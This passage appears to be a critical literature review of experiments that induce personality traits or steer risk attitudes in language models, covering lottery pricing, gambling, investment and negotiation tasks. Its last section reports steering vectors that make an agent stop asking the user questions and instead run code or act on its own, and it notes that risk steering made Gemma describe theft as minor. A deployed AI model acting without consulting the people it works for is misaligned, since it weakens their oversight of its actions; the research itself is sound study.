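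The results for loss aversion also fit this explanation. For all five traits, λ was higher toward the unflattering end of the scale, which had adjectives such as "careless", "timid", "dishonest", "anxious" and "uncreative". Rerunning the experiment without the words about intelligence would help separate risk attitude from competence.

A less likely explanation is that the adjectives in the prompts directly suggested risk-taking. None of the openness adjectives refers to risk, although "spontaneous" comes fairly close. The extraversion list includes "bold" and "adventurous and daring", yet extraversion changed α much less.

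### The same trait in other models

With GPT-4-Turbo, openness had the opposite effect overall. As openness rose, α fell by 0.096 per level and β by 0.092, so more open personas were more risk-averse about gains. But within the low levels (1 and 3) and within the higher ones (5, 7 and 9), both parameters mostly rose with openness, as they did in GPT-4o. The reversal came from the step between the two groups, where the antonyms enter the prompt, so a study that varied only the intensifiers would have missed it. GPT-4-Turbo's parameters followed the expected order between "extremely uncreative" and "uncreative", but not between "uncreative" and "creative".

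*Investigating the Impact of LLM Personality on Cognitive Bias Manifestation* (He and Liu, 2025) tested four models on written scenarios, such as a choice between medical treatments or between business investments. The study described the outcomes either as gains or as losses and measured how much more often the model picked the riskier option in the loss version. The paper calls this difference risk aversion, although it measures sensitivity to framing. Prospect theory predicts a positive difference for people, who tend to avoid risk with gains and accept it with losses.

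| Model | No persona | Open | Conscientious | Extraverted | Agreeable | Neurotic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.044 | 0.338 | 0.166 | 0.337 | 0.323 | 0.201 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.544 | 0.397 | 0.353 | 0.390 | 0.436 | 0.382 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.428 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.160 | 0.210 | 0.407 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.074 | 0.344 | 0.000 | 0.409 | 0.000 | 0.172 |

Every persona increased the gap in GPT-4o and reduced it in GPT-4o-mini. At least in those two models, having a persona at all seems to matter about as much as which trait it has. A gap of exactly zero is hard to interpret, because the model may have ignored the framing or may have picked the same option every time.

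He and Liu's openness result for GPT-4o conflicts with Hartley and colleagues'. If openness moves both α and β toward 1, it should make the model treat gains and losses more alike. But in He and Liu's scenarios, high openness produced a gap of 0.338, while a persona with the trait reversed left a gap of only about 0.001. The studies used different tasks and prompts, so this isn't a failed replication, but "openness makes GPT-4o more risk-neutral" is too general a conclusion to draw from the lottery prices.

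Another weakness of fitted parameters is that the fitting procedure returns numbers even when the theory describes the model badly. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, fitted many kinds of utility function, including prospect theory's, to choices between pairs of lotteries, then tested how well the best function predicted new choices by the same model. Its predictions were right 94% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 83% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but only 60% for a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, where guessing would give 50%. An α fitted to that last model's choices would give very little information about its behaviour.

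Wang and colleagues also tried prompts that asked directly for an aggressive or a cautious attitude. On a 13-item financial questionnaire, where higher scores mean more risk tolerance, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 22.7 with a neutral prompt, 44.6 with an aggressive one and 15.9 with a cautious one. The version without instruction training had a narrower range, with scores of 26.9, 38.2 and 17.9. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) found that direct statements about risk can also change choices, in their case those of Llama-3.3-70B in a foraging game. But a direct statement tells the model which choice to make, so its effect is not evidence about a broader trait. Wang and colleagues found that further training controlled risk preference more stably than prompting did.

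### Three risk vectors for Gemma

Steering offers a way to change risk-taking without describing a person at all. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, derived a risk vector for the open model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct in three ways:

1. **Contrasting words.** They recorded the model's activations for words such as "danger", "gamble" and "daring", and for words such as "safety", "guarantee" and "prudence". The average difference was the vector.
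2. **Stated prices.** They created gambles that paid $0, $50 or $100 with varying probabilities and asked the model how much it would pay to play each one. They also recorded its activations while it gave a one-word verdict on each gamble's appeal. A regression then found the combination of activations that best predicted the prices, and its coefficients became the vector.
3. **Repeated choices.** They offered the model two such gambles, kept the one it chose, replaced the other with a random gamble and asked again, for 3,000 choices in all. They then ran the same kind of regression, this time to predict how strongly the model preferred each gamble.

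The third method is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, a technique for sampling from a distribution that one can't write down. It works if the model accepts a new gamble *z′* over the current gamble *z* with probability

$$A(z', z) = \frac{\pi(z')}{\pi(z) + \pi(z')}$$

where π measures how much the model likes a gamble. Suppose it likes one gamble three times as much as another. It then picks the better one in three out of four direct comparisons, and over a long run of choices it holds that gamble three times as often. The record of which gambles it held thus reveals π without ever asking for a price.

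Zhu and colleagues tested the vectors on four decisions. In the first, the model could take $3,000 for certain or an 80% chance of $4,000, which is worth $3,200 on average. In the second, it could take $5 for certain or a 5% chance of $100, which is also worth $5 on average. The other two replaced the gains with losses. People tend to take the sure $3,000 gain but gamble when facing a sure $3,000 loss. In the decisions with a 5% chance, they tend to gamble for the $100 gain but accept the sure $5 loss.

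The word-contrast vector had little effect on Gemma's choices. The other two shifted them toward the gamble when Zhu and colleagues added the vector and toward the certain option when they subtracted it. The choice of words is a likely reason the word-contrast vector failed. Its "risk" list includes "threat", "peril" and "loss", while its "safety" list includes "gain". A vector built from these lists may make danger more prominent in the model's processing without necessarily making the model more willing to accept it.

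The two successful vectors were produced without describing a cautious or daring character, so a trait description could not have leaked into the result, as it could have with the persona prompts and the altruism vector in earlier experiments. But the regressions identified activations associated with attractive gambles, and a gamble can be attractive for its high payoff as well as its risk. The vectors may therefore partly encode "this is a good bet". Repeating the test with gambles that have a much lower expected value than the sure option would show whether steered Gemma accepts bad bets too.

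The test was also lenient. Zhu and colleagues chose the best layer for each vector by its effect on the same four decisions they then used to compare the vectors. Those layers were 41, 39 and 39, close to the model's output, where a vector can directly make one answer more likely than another. In their sample prompt, the gamble is option A and the sure amount is option B. Unless they swapped the order in other runs, a vector that only made the letter A more likely would have appeared to increase risk-taking.

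Zhu and colleagues also tested the vectors by having Gemma rate the risk of 150 real-world activities from 1 to 7. The vector from repeated choices changed these ratings most, and it also affected the model's text. When steered toward risk, Gemma described stealing a cable TV connection as "a slightly more minor offense compared to some other types of theft", but when steered away from risk, it called the same act unethical. The vector evidently affected how seriously the model treats wrongdoing, as well as its decisions about money. However, it affected ratings most at layer 8 and choices most at layer 39, so the researchers didn't find a single intervention that was best for both.

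The vectors from prices and choices didn't always match either, though both should represent Gemma's risk preference. Their correlation was −0.63 at layer 1, about zero at layer 10 and 0.64 at layer 41. At layer 1, the two vectors would have steered the model in largely opposite directions.

### Rich and poor gamblers

Repeated bets can show whether an agent knows when to stop, which a single lottery can't. Dubedy (2026), in *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models*, had GPT-4.1 play a simulated slot machine for up to 50 rounds. Each round, the model either placed a bet or ended the session, and a win paid double the stake. Bets won 50% of the time on one machine and 35% on another. On a third, the chance of winning started at 40% and rose by five percentage points after each loss, up to 80%. Dubedy did not tell the model the odds.

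The model played as one of three personas, with 50 sessions on each machine.

| Persona | Starting balance | Goal in the prompt | Mean rounds | Median rounds | Most common strategy label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | $10,000 | "Preserve wealth and avoid unnecessary risk." | 1.1 | 1 | Risk-averse |
| Middle | $500 | "Achieve steady growth while managing risk." | 7.8 | 5 | Risk-averse |
| Poor | $50 | "Take calculated risks to improve your financial situation." | 37.4 | 50 | Risk-seeking (about 85% of rounds) |

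The Rich persona usually left without betting. Its 150 sessions contained 166 rounds, counting the round in which the model stops each session, which implies about 16 bets in total. The round counts also imply that the Poor persona chose to leave in only about five of its 150 sessions, so most of its shorter sessions presumably ended when the money ran out. It bet $6.74 on average, less than the Middle persona's $22.48 but a much larger share of its starting balance (13.5% against 4.5%).

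Dubedy argues that GPT-4.1 reproduced prospect theory without being told to, because a poor person is in the domain of losses, where the theory predicts risk-seeking. But prospect theory measures gains and losses from a reference point, and having only $50 isn't a loss unless the agent's reference point is above $50. The prompt doesn't state a reference point, though the goal of improving a bad financial situation may imply one.

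The more serious problem is that the personas differ in three ways at once: their social labels, their balances (by a factor of up to 200) and their goals. The goals alone could produce the whole result. An agent told to avoid unnecessary risk should leave a slot machine, and one told to take calculated risks has in effect been told to play. Dubedy acknowledges the difference in balances as a limitation. On the goals, he replies that the Poor prompt doesn't specify sessions 34 times as long as the Rich persona's or a risk-seeking label in 85% of rounds. It doesn't, but an instruction can have a large effect without specifying its size. Swapping the goals would help separate these explanations. If a Rich persona told to take calculated risks still left at once, the wealth label or the balance would be contributing to the result.

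The Poor persona's play also doesn't look very calculated. On the 35% machine, every dollar staked loses 30 cents on average, and the model had up to 50 rounds to notice this. Yet the risk estimate it reported each round hardly changed during a session (a correlation of 0.03 with the round number). In that condition it also labeled itself both "cautious" and "risk-seeking" in the same round 302 times. Whether it kept betting barely depended on the machine, much as some personas' rate of cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma barely depended on the opponent.

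Dubedy also looked for what triggers stopping and found that uncertainty best distinguished stopping from playing. It averaged 67 out of 100 when the model stopped and 50 when it played. But nearly all the stops came from the Rich and Middle personas, and most of the bets came from the Poor one, so the gap may reflect differences between personas rather than a rise in uncertainty before stopping. Comparing rounds within the Middle persona, which both played and stopped often, would be more informative.

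### Choosing among five companies

Borman, Pizzato and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLM Personas Dream of Bull Markets?*, avoided both of the gambling study's confounds. They gave GPT-4 personas covering all 243 combinations of low, medium and high on the Big Five, so they could estimate each trait's effect separately. Every persona had the same $1,000 and the same task. The prompt listed only the trait names and levels, so no adjective such as "daring" suggested an answer.

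Each persona invested its money in one of five companies. The prompt gave a percentage return for each and a probability of losing the investment. Borman and colleagues designed the first three to have equal expected value, and the arithmetic confirms it if the return is what an investor earns when the investment doesn't fail:

| Company | Return | Chance of loss | Expected value of $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
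| Diamond | 5% | 10% | 0.9 × 1.05 = $0.945 |
| Platinum | 35% | 30% | 0.7 × 1.35 = $0.945 |
| Emerald | 89% | 50% | 0.5 × 1.89 = $0.945 |
| Ruby (eco-conscious) | 25% | 30% | 0.7 × 1.25 = $0.875 |
| Sapphire (new technology) | 80% | 60% | 0.4 × 1.80 = $0.720 |

All five investments lose money on average, and the personas could not keep the cash instead. The task therefore measures how an agent chooses among bad bets, and a cautious agent might have preferred none of them. The prompt also calls the percentage an "expected return on investment", which in finance normally already accounts for the chance of loss. A model that read it that way would see Emerald as by far the best investment on average, so choosing it would be weak evidence of risk appetite.

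Borman and colleagues counted an investment in Emerald or Sapphire as risky. Openness and extraversion made such investments more likely, while conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism made them less likely. All five effects were in the direction the researchers expected from studies of people. This is better evidence for a trait effect than the slot machine results, because the persona didn't mention money or risk. But the researchers also instructed the model to make all its actions fit the personality. GPT-4 may have chosen what it predicted an open or neurotic person would choose, in which case the results measure its knowledge of personality as much as any disposition.

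Sapphire makes the openness result harder to interpret. It pays less than Emerald and fails more often, so an investor who cared only about large payoffs would never pick it. Its one attraction is its description as "a cutting edge company exploring new technology", which should appeal to an open persona whether or not it likes risk. Reporting Emerald and Sapphire separately would show how much of the effect came from a taste for novelty.

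Before investing, a persona could research each company up to five times, either alone or by asking an expert, although the research produced no information. Borman and colleagues treated short research as a sign of impulsiveness. Four traits had the expected effect on research length, but neuroticism did not. They expected anxious personas to research longer, but most of the highly neurotic ones used fewer than 5 of the 25 possible research steps. Neuroticism therefore made the model decide more hastily, even though it also made the model more cautious about what it bought.

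In a separate questionnaire on risk, only three of the five traits had effects in the expected direction, and Borman and colleagues conclude that the personas resemble people more closely in a simulation than in a survey. However, the two measures differ, because the survey covered how much risk and profit a persona perceived in an investment, not how much risk it would accept. A cautious person and a bold one can agree that an investment is risky and still choose differently.

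### Dividing money between stocks and bonds

Companies that want an agent to invest for a customer are more likely to have a description of the customer than a Big Five profile. Liu, Yang and Tam (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, therefore used 400 invented people with a name, age, occupation and interests. Qwen2.5-72B wrote the descriptions, and two small open models, Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, decided for each person how to split $10 between an S&P 500 stock fund and a 10-year Treasury note.

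Llama put an average of $6.33 into stocks for men and $5.11 for women, and OLMo put in $7.13 and $6.50. Llama also invested less for older people, with $6.51 in stocks for those in their twenties and $4.31 for those in their fifties. These are demographic stereotypes rather than trait effects, and even the role of gender is uncertain because the descriptions also mention jobs and hobbies. One sample character, for example, is a young man interested in day trading. If Qwen gave such details to men more often, they could explain the gender gap. Changing only the name and pronouns in each description would test this.

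The market data in the prompt mattered more than the customer's gender. When Liu and colleagues showed Llama historical returns from recessions instead of other periods, its average stock investment for men fell from $6.76 to $4.43. That $2.33 drop is nearly twice the difference between the amounts it invested for men and women.

The persona effects almost disappeared when Liu and colleagues moved from allocations to lottery prices. Llama's average α was 1.218 for men and 1.219 for women, and OLMo's was 1.005 for both. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models can't apply a persona's risk preference in a complex task. Another possible explanation is that their prompt stated each lottery's expected value next to the certain amounts on offer. A model could simply compare each amount with the expected value and ignore the persona, which would produce α values near 1, like OLMo's.

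Liu and colleagues then used direct preference optimization to train both models to prefer statements about risk that fit each persona. They tested the models on new personas whose descriptions explicitly state their attitude to risk. Before training, Llama's λ was 0.42 for personas described as risk-seeking about both gains and losses and 0.32 for those described as risk-averse about both, so it gave losses slightly less weight for the risk-averse group. Training corrected the order, with λ at 0.16 for the risk-seeking group and 0.55 for the risk-averse group. But loss-averse people have a λ above 1, and an agent with a λ of 0.55 would still give losses only about half the weight of equal gains when investing for a risk-averse customer.

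## Concessions and agreement in negotiation

The terms of a negotiation change as the two sides talk. Each side can concede or hold out, and holding out may leave both with nothing. An induced trait could therefore change how much an agent concedes, how often it reaches a deal and what the deal is worth, or it could change only the tone of the agent's messages.

### Conceding over a refund

Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026), in *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, gave the same trait prompts to agents in four kinds of conversation, two of which required a decision. In one of these, the agent with the personality was a buyer demanding a refund. The seller, an agent with no assigned personality, wanted the buyer to remove a negative review, and the two could also bargain over an apology. The buyer started by asking for all its money back, and its concession at each turn was

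$$\text{Concession} = 100\% - \text{refund offer}$$

where the refund offer is the share of the price that the buyer proposes to get back. A buyer who would settle for 60% has conceded 40%.

Highly agreeable buyers conceded gradually, reaching more than 40% by the final turns. Buyers low in agreeableness or high in neuroticism stayed below 10% for most of the dialogue, and the openness and extraversion conditions ended around 20–25%. The induced traits clearly affected how much buyers conceded as well as their tone.

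The prompts may account for much of the gap between agreeable and disagreeable buyers. They described the agreeable agent as "cooperative" and "trusting" and the disagreeable one as "argumentative" and "hostile", which is close to instructing each how to bargain. There is also no curve for a buyer without an assigned personality, so it is unclear which of the two prompts changed the buyer's behavior. The neuroticism result is harder to explain by the prompt's wording. Words such as "anxious", "insecure" and "easily stressed" are not instructions to hold out, and one might have expected an insecure buyer to give in.

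The formula also covers only one issue, the refund. It therefore records a trade as a concession when a buyer accepts a smaller refund in return for an apology, and it records no concession when a buyer drops its demand for an apology but still wants a full refund.

### The same traits in a joint decision

In the second task, which Han and colleagues call the survival task, the two agents had to agree on the order in which to rescue five artworks from a museum fire. The agents started with opposite rankings. The table shows how often each kind of agent reached agreement in the two tasks.

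| Trait | Refund, high | Refund, low | Artworks, high | Artworks, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0% | 0% | 90% | 50% |
| Conscientiousness | 10% | 0% | 50% | 60% |
| Extraversion | 10% | 20% | 80% | 40% |
| Agreeableness | 20% | 0% | 90% | 70% |
| Neuroticism | 0% | 10% | 90% | 30% |

Agents agreed much more often when ranking artworks than when negotiating a refund, and the effect of neuroticism reversed. Highly neurotic agents never settled the refund dispute, but they agreed on an artwork ranking 90% of the time, three times as often as calm agents. Agreeable buyers failed to settle 80% of their disputes despite their concessions.

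Han and colleagues don't name the model or report the number of dialogues. Every rate is a multiple of 10%, which would fit ten dialogues per condition. If so, the agreeable buyers' 20% is two agreements, compared with none for the disagreeable buyers, and chance could easily produce that difference. The neuroticism gap over the artworks would be nine agreements compared with three, which is harder to attribute to chance.

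To measure movement in this task, Han and colleagues added up how many places each artwork had shifted from the agent's original ranking:

$$\text{SRD}_t = \sum_{i=1}^{5} \left| r_i^{\text{initial}} - r_i^{(t)} \right|$$

Here $r_i^{\text{initial}}$ is artwork $i$'s starting rank and $r_i^{(t)}$ is its rank in round $t$. Agents high in agreeableness or openness scored about 6 or 7 in later rounds, while those low in either trait stayed below 3. Adopting the partner's ranking outright would score 12, so agents high in either trait moved about half that distance. But the score doesn't record the direction of movement. Suppose an agent starts with A, B, C, D, E and its partner with E, D, C, B, A. If the agent then proposes B, A, C, E, D, it scores 4, but by the same measure it is as far from the partner's ranking as before. Measuring the distance to the partner's ranking would distinguish concession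 from reshuffling.

The agents' vocabulary reflected little of these differences between tasks. On a standard word-count measure of positive-emotion words, agreeable agents scored 10.3 and disagreeable agents 4.6 in the refund dispute. In the negotiation over artworks, the scores were 10.4 and 4.7.

Han and colleagues interpret the variation through Whole Trait Theory, which treats a trait as a range of momentary states that shifts with a person's goals and situation. On this view, an agent that is stubborn over a refund and flexible over artworks is adapting, as a person would. That may be right, but almost any difference between tasks would fit the theory unless it predicts beforehand which traits will matter in which tasks. The interpretation would be more convincing if someone had predicted that anxious agents would refuse to settle a refund but agree readily on a ranking of artworks.

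### Reading deal rates and points together

*SOTOPIA-S4* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2025) presents a platform for simulating social interactions and demonstrates it with a job negotiation, in which a simulated candidate and an AI hiring manager bargain over salary and start date. The candidate earns 1,500 points for each extra $5,000 in salary, up to 6,000 points, and up to 2,400 points for the start date. The manager loses a point for every point the candidate gains.

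| Candidate | Deals made | Average points (of 8,400) |
|---|---|---|
| High agreeableness | 95% | 5,227.5 |
| Low agreeableness | 0% | 4,180 |
| Extraverted | 60% | 4,802.5 |
| Introverted | 60% | 4,477.5 |

Disagreeable candidates averaged 4,180 points without making a single deal, so these points can't be what the candidates took home. The figure is almost exactly half of the 8,400 available, and it may reflect where the bargaining stood when it stopped. The value of a bargaining style depends on both columns:

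$$E = p\,m + (1-p)\,b$$

where $p$ is the share of talks that end in a deal, $m$ is the average payoff from those deals, and $b$ is what the agent gets when talks fail. With $p = 0$, the disagreeable candidate gets $b$, whatever its points say. If it has no other job offer, that is nothing. If it has a better offer elsewhere, walking away every time could be the right choice, but the scenario as Zhou and colleagues describe it mentions no such alternative.

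Reporting only the deal rate would be just as misleading, because an agent can close every deal by accepting whatever the other side proposes. The agreeable candidates evidently didn't do this, since they averaged 62% of the available points. The table gives only weak evidence about whether disagreeable candidates demanded different salaries. The gap in points between the two groups is smaller than one salary step, and there are no agreed salaries to compare.

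A deal rate of zero also looks more like a caricature of disagreeableness than a tendency toward it. A disagreeable person may bargain harder and walk away more often, but still takes a job when the terms are good enough, so a similar tendency in an agent would produce some deals. An agent that never makes a deal may have interpreted "disagreeable" as "refuse", much as GPT-4o with agreeableness set to 1 never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma. Testing intermediate trait levels would help distinguish a tendency from a blanket refusal, because a tendency should lower the deal rate gradually. It would also help to have the manager improve its offer until the candidate either accepts or has rejected the best terms available.

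The sample may be too small to show that disagreeable candidates always refuse deals. Zhou and colleagues give neither the model nor the number of episodes, but the 95% deal rate for agreeable candidates implies about 20 or more. If there were also 20 episodes with disagreeable candidates, zero deals would be compatible with a true rate as high as 14%. The rows must also come from unequal or different sets of episodes, because equal numbers of agreeable and disagreeable candidates would give an overall deal rate of 47.5%, yet extraverts and introverts both closed 60%.

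A follow-up with GPT-4o, *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (Cohen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), got a different result for points. Its 2,000 simulations covered five scenarios, including the original hiring task and a version in which the start date mattered less to the candidate. Agreeableness lowered the candidate's points in both versions of the hiring task. When 290 real participants replaced the simulated users, agreeableness had only minor effects, although just 25 of them scored low on it. In another dispute task, *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (2026) likewise found that agreeableness lowered models' scores, while no trait predicted people's scores.

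### Agreeable opponents and hard bargainers

Noh and Chang (2024), in *LLMs with Personalities in Multi-issue Negotiation Games*, found a trade-off between closing deals and winning good terms. They gave GPT-4-turbo ten personalities, each high or low on one Big Five trait, and paired every personality with every other and with itself. In 1,000 games the two agents divided $100. In another 500 they divided ten apples, ten bananas and ten crepes, which they valued differently. The agents alternated offers for up to six rounds, and both got nothing if they hadn't agreed by then.

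When failed talks counted as zero, the personalities that failed least often had the highest payoffs, and these tended to be the accommodating ones. Among completed deals dividing the $100, agents with low agreeableness did best. Against highly agreeable opponents, they took an average of $67 when they made the opening offer and $59 when they responded to one. Highly agreeable agents didn't out-earn any personality. Agreeableness made the agent easier to exploit, as it did with steered Mistral-Nemo in the prisoner's dilemma.

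Agents agreed in only 64.3% of the $100 games, and the disagreeable agent reached no deals with some opponents, including copies of itself. If a failed negotiation pays nothing, an agent that gets $67 per deal earns more on average than it would from a guaranteed even split only when more than about 75% of its negotiations succeed. A hard bargainer therefore does well among agreeable agents but badly against other hard bargainers.

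Highly agreeable agents did worse in negotiations over money, but this disadvantage mostly disappeared when agents divided ten apples, ten bananas and ten crepes. One agent valued an apple at $1, a banana at $2 and a crepe at $3, while the other valued an apple at $3, a banana at $2 and a crepe at $1. Splitting every item equally gives each agent $30, but if each takes all ten of its favourite item and half the bananas, both get $40. Agents agreed in 89% of these games, and highly agreeable agents were better at finding such trades, which made up for much of their disadvantage.

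Noh and Chang conclude that the models were generally fair rather than rational, where a rational agent maximises its own payoff. If both agents were rational, the first-round responder would have a large advantage because it makes the final offer in round six. Its opponent should accept even $1, since refusing leaves it with nothing, so the first-round responder should keep $99. The actual splits were far more even. In 64 of the 130 fruit-and-crepe games that reached the last round, an agent refused the final offer, leaving both with nothing.

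A refusal could express a commitment to fairness, or the agent could be copying its prompt. Every agent's prompt included a sample turn with the line "I won't accept a worse offer" and an explanation that the goal is to lowball the opponent. An agent that copies this stance may keep refusing when it no longer makes sense to. Noh and Chang also suggest that models have built-in guardrails that make them fair by default, but they didn't measure this default because every agent they tested had a personality.

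The trait descriptions also specify behaviour. The highly agreeable agent is described as one that "yields under conflict" and "defers", which are instructions to concede. The disagreeable agent is described as "aggressive", "competitive" and "rational", and the inclusion of "rational" makes it unsurprising that Noh and Chang associate low agreeableness with rational tendencies. Removing these phrases and keeping "willing to help others" would show whether kindness alone makes an agent exploitable.

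### Politeness, price and high opening offers

In price bargaining, an agent can become more polite without getting a better price. In *From Passive to Persuasive*, Chebrolu, Jaidka and Yeo (2025) steered Llama-3.1-8B toward polite, strategic bargaining while it negotiated with Mistral-7B-Instruct over items from an online marketplace. Its friendly-politeness score rose by about 0.46 over several turns, about twenty times the gain in a single reply. This score measures only wording. Whether a customer would pay less depends on the agreement rate and the final price, which Chebrolu and colleagues treat as separate measures.

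In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether personality affects how vulnerable a buyer is to a high opening offer. They gave the agents random Big Five profiles and ran 322 negotiations per condition, with and without instructing the seller to start above its target price. High openings raised the final price in all four models tested as both buyer and seller. But across six buyer models, including two trained for extended reasoning, the correlations between the buyer's traits and how much the high opening hurt the buyer were all between −0.10 and 0.10, and none was significant.

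This suggests that the traits had little influence on how much more a buyer lost when the seller opened high. They could still have affected the price itself, since an agreeable buyer could pay more than a disagreeable one under both kinds of opening and still lose the same additional amount to a high one. The choice of model mattered more. When warned about the tactic, the reasoning model o1 lost about a third less than GPT-4o did.

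Takenami and colleagues also had the agents rate their satisfaction afterwards. In 32 of the 50 negotiations between GPT-4o agents that they examined closely, the buyer was more satisfied after the high opening, even though high openings led to higher prices. An agent's satisfaction rating is therefore a poor substitute for the price as a measure of how well it negotiated.

### Warmth and dominance as separate settings

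Agreeableness combines friendliness with a willingness to yield, and the experiments above changed both at once. Vaccaro and Curhan (2026), in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, propose a design that could separate them. It sets each agent's warmth (concern for the other side) and dominance (how strongly the agent advances its own interests) on scales from 0 to 100. A researcher could then hold warmth at 80 and vary dominance, or the reverse. Few human negotiators are both warm and dominant, though that combination is ideal according to many negotiation theories.

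The design also varies the personas of both negotiators. Five levels on each scale give 25 personas and 625 pairings, counting which persona takes which role. Running a hundred negotiations per pairing would require 62,500 negotiations, which is impractical with people but feasible with agents. Researchers could also test whether the best settings change when the parties have several issues to trade, or whether an agent does better by starting warm and becoming dominant later.

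The proposal reports no new experiment and relies mainly on a competition described in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro et al., 2025). The 253 entrants wrote prompts for GPT-4o-mini agents, which then played about 120,000 negotiations, and GPT-4.5 scored each prompt for warmth. Agents with warmer prompts reached more deals, and in negotiations over several issues they earned more points overall. When they did reach a deal, however, they earned fewer points than colder agents, while dominant agents claimed more. A later version of the study, with over 180,000 negotiations, again linked warmth to better outcomes and dominance to claiming value.

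These results are based on the points agents scored, not only on how friendly their language was. But the entrants chose how warm to make their prompts, and those who wrote warmer ones may also have prepared their agents better. Assigning warmth at random, as Vaccaro and Curhan propose, would remove this problem.

Selection may also explain part of the drop in points per deal. Suppose one opponent will give up 60 points and another only 30. A cold agent that makes a deal only with the first averages 60 per deal, while a warm agent that gets the same terms from both averages 45. The warm agent bargained just as well, but its average is lower because it also completed the deal that the cold agent lost. Comparing offers at a fixed round across all negotiations, including those that fail, would avoid this problem, and concession curves like those from the refund dispute allow that comparison.

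Numerical settings don't prevent leakage either. If a framework defines dominance as advancing one's own interests, an agent told to be highly dominant has more or less been told to claim value. Vaccaro and Curhan add that a step from 60 to 70 in warmth may not equal one from 70 to 80, and that the same setting may produce different behaviour in another model or negotiation. They suggest checking the settings with questionnaires, human ratings and analysis of the agents' messages. Recording how much each agent concedes when its opponent refuses to concede would also check its offers.

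## Tool use, planning and teamwork

In a negotiation, an agent can offer, accept or refuse. An agent that does someone's work has more options, such as searching the web, running a program, passing part of the job to another agent, or stopping to ask the user a question. Researchers can count these actions because each one leaves an entry in a log.

### Turning a probe into a steering vector

Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, built vectors for five dispositions in Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B: autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, risk-taking and deference. The model is a mixture of experts, so each token passes through only a few of its many sub-networks, and about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters are active at a time.

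The vectors rely on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate, smaller network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Here an activation has 2,048 numbers and the dictionary has 16,384 features, of which at most 64 or 96 can be non-zero at once. Each feature has its own direction among the activations, so the autoencoder can also translate features back. The method has four steps:

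1. Write pairs of prompts, one that should bring out a disposition strongly and one that should suppress it, and run both through the model.
2. Convert the activation at the last word-piece of each prompt into features.
3. Fit a probe, in this case a linear regression that predicts from the features whether a prompt was the strong version (1) or the weak one (0). The probe gives every feature a weight.
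4. Multiply each feature's direction by its weight and add up the results.

With $w_j$ for the weight of feature $j$ and $d_j$ for its direction, the steering vector is

$$v = \sum_j w_j\, d_j$$

Suppose activations had two numbers and three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). If the probe's weights are 2, −1 and 0.5, then $v$ is (2.3, −0.6). Steering adds a multiple $\alpha$ of this vector to the activation, as in the simpler methods. Yap didn't adjust the features inside the autoencoder because the autoencoder sets all but the strongest features to zero, so a small increase in a weak feature would disappear.

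### From asking to acting

Yap ran the model on 50 scenarios with tools for searching the web, running code, reading and writing files, and asking the user questions. The tools returned prepared responses, and each run lasted up to five turns. The table shows the tool calls without steering and with the three vectors that worked best.

| | Unsteered | Autonomy (α = 2) | Tool use (α = 3) | Deference (α = 2, prompt only) |
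|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total tool calls | 67 | 111 | 213 | 87 |
| Asked the user | 78% | 5% | 6% | 16% |
| Searched the web | 22% | 44% | 88% | 63% |
| Ran code | 0% | 48% | 5% | 15% |
| Read or wrote files | 0% | 3% | under 1% | 6% |

These are shares of calls, not of scenarios, and the unsteered model made no tool call in 38% of scenarios. Across all 50 scenarios, autonomy steering cut the model's questions to the user from 52 to 6 and raised its other tool calls from 15 to 105. The increase in other calls was 1.01 standard deviations (Cohen's d; 95% confidence interval 0.60 to 1.43).

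This is a change in action, because the model can't run a program just by sounding more confident. It is unclear whether the change was an improvement, because Yap counted calls without checking whether the model finished the task or had needed the answer to the question it skipped. The useful range was also narrow, since the model stopped calling tools at α = 5.

Steering had a significant effect when applied only while the model read the prompt, but not when applied only while it wrote its response. Yap concludes that whether the model asks or acts is determined before it starts writing. But steering during both stages worked better than steering during the prompt alone, so the writing stage may also contribute once steering during the prompt has shifted the model.

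### One disposition instead of five

If the five vectors represent five separate traits, each should have its largest effect on its own trait. Yap scored every run on five measures: autonomy (the model never asked the user), tool use (the number of calls other than questions to the user), persistence (the number of turns), risk (the share of calls that ran code or wrote files) and deference (the model asked the user at least once). The table gives the effect of each vector at α = 2, in standard deviations.

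| Measure | Autonomy vector | Tool-use vector | Persistence vector | Risk vector | Deference vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.94 | 0.68 | 1.29 | 1.29 | 0.52 |
| Tool use | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.75 |
| Persistence | 0.37 | 0.08 | −0.52 | −0.49 | 0.19 |
| Risk | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Deference | −0.94 | −0.68 | −1.29 | −1.29 | −0.52 |

All five vectors, including the one for deference, raised autonomy and lowered deference. The persistence vector made runs shorter. Yap concludes that the model has one main "agency axis" between deferring to the user and acting independently, and that the intended traits only affect details such as which tool the model prefers.

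The measures exaggerate this result. Autonomy and deference both depend on whether the model asked anything, but are scored in opposite directions. A run with no tool calls therefore counts as autonomous, which inflates the scores of the persistence and risk vectors, because these mostly suppressed questions without replacing them with other actions. Replacing a question with a program also raises the tool-use and risk scores, so one change in behaviour moves four of the five measures. Yap acknowledges that richer measures might reveal more specific effects.

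The deference result may partly come from how Yap's prompts defined the trait. They described deference as taking instructions literally, avoiding challenges and holding back suggestions. An agent like that might do the task without asking anything.

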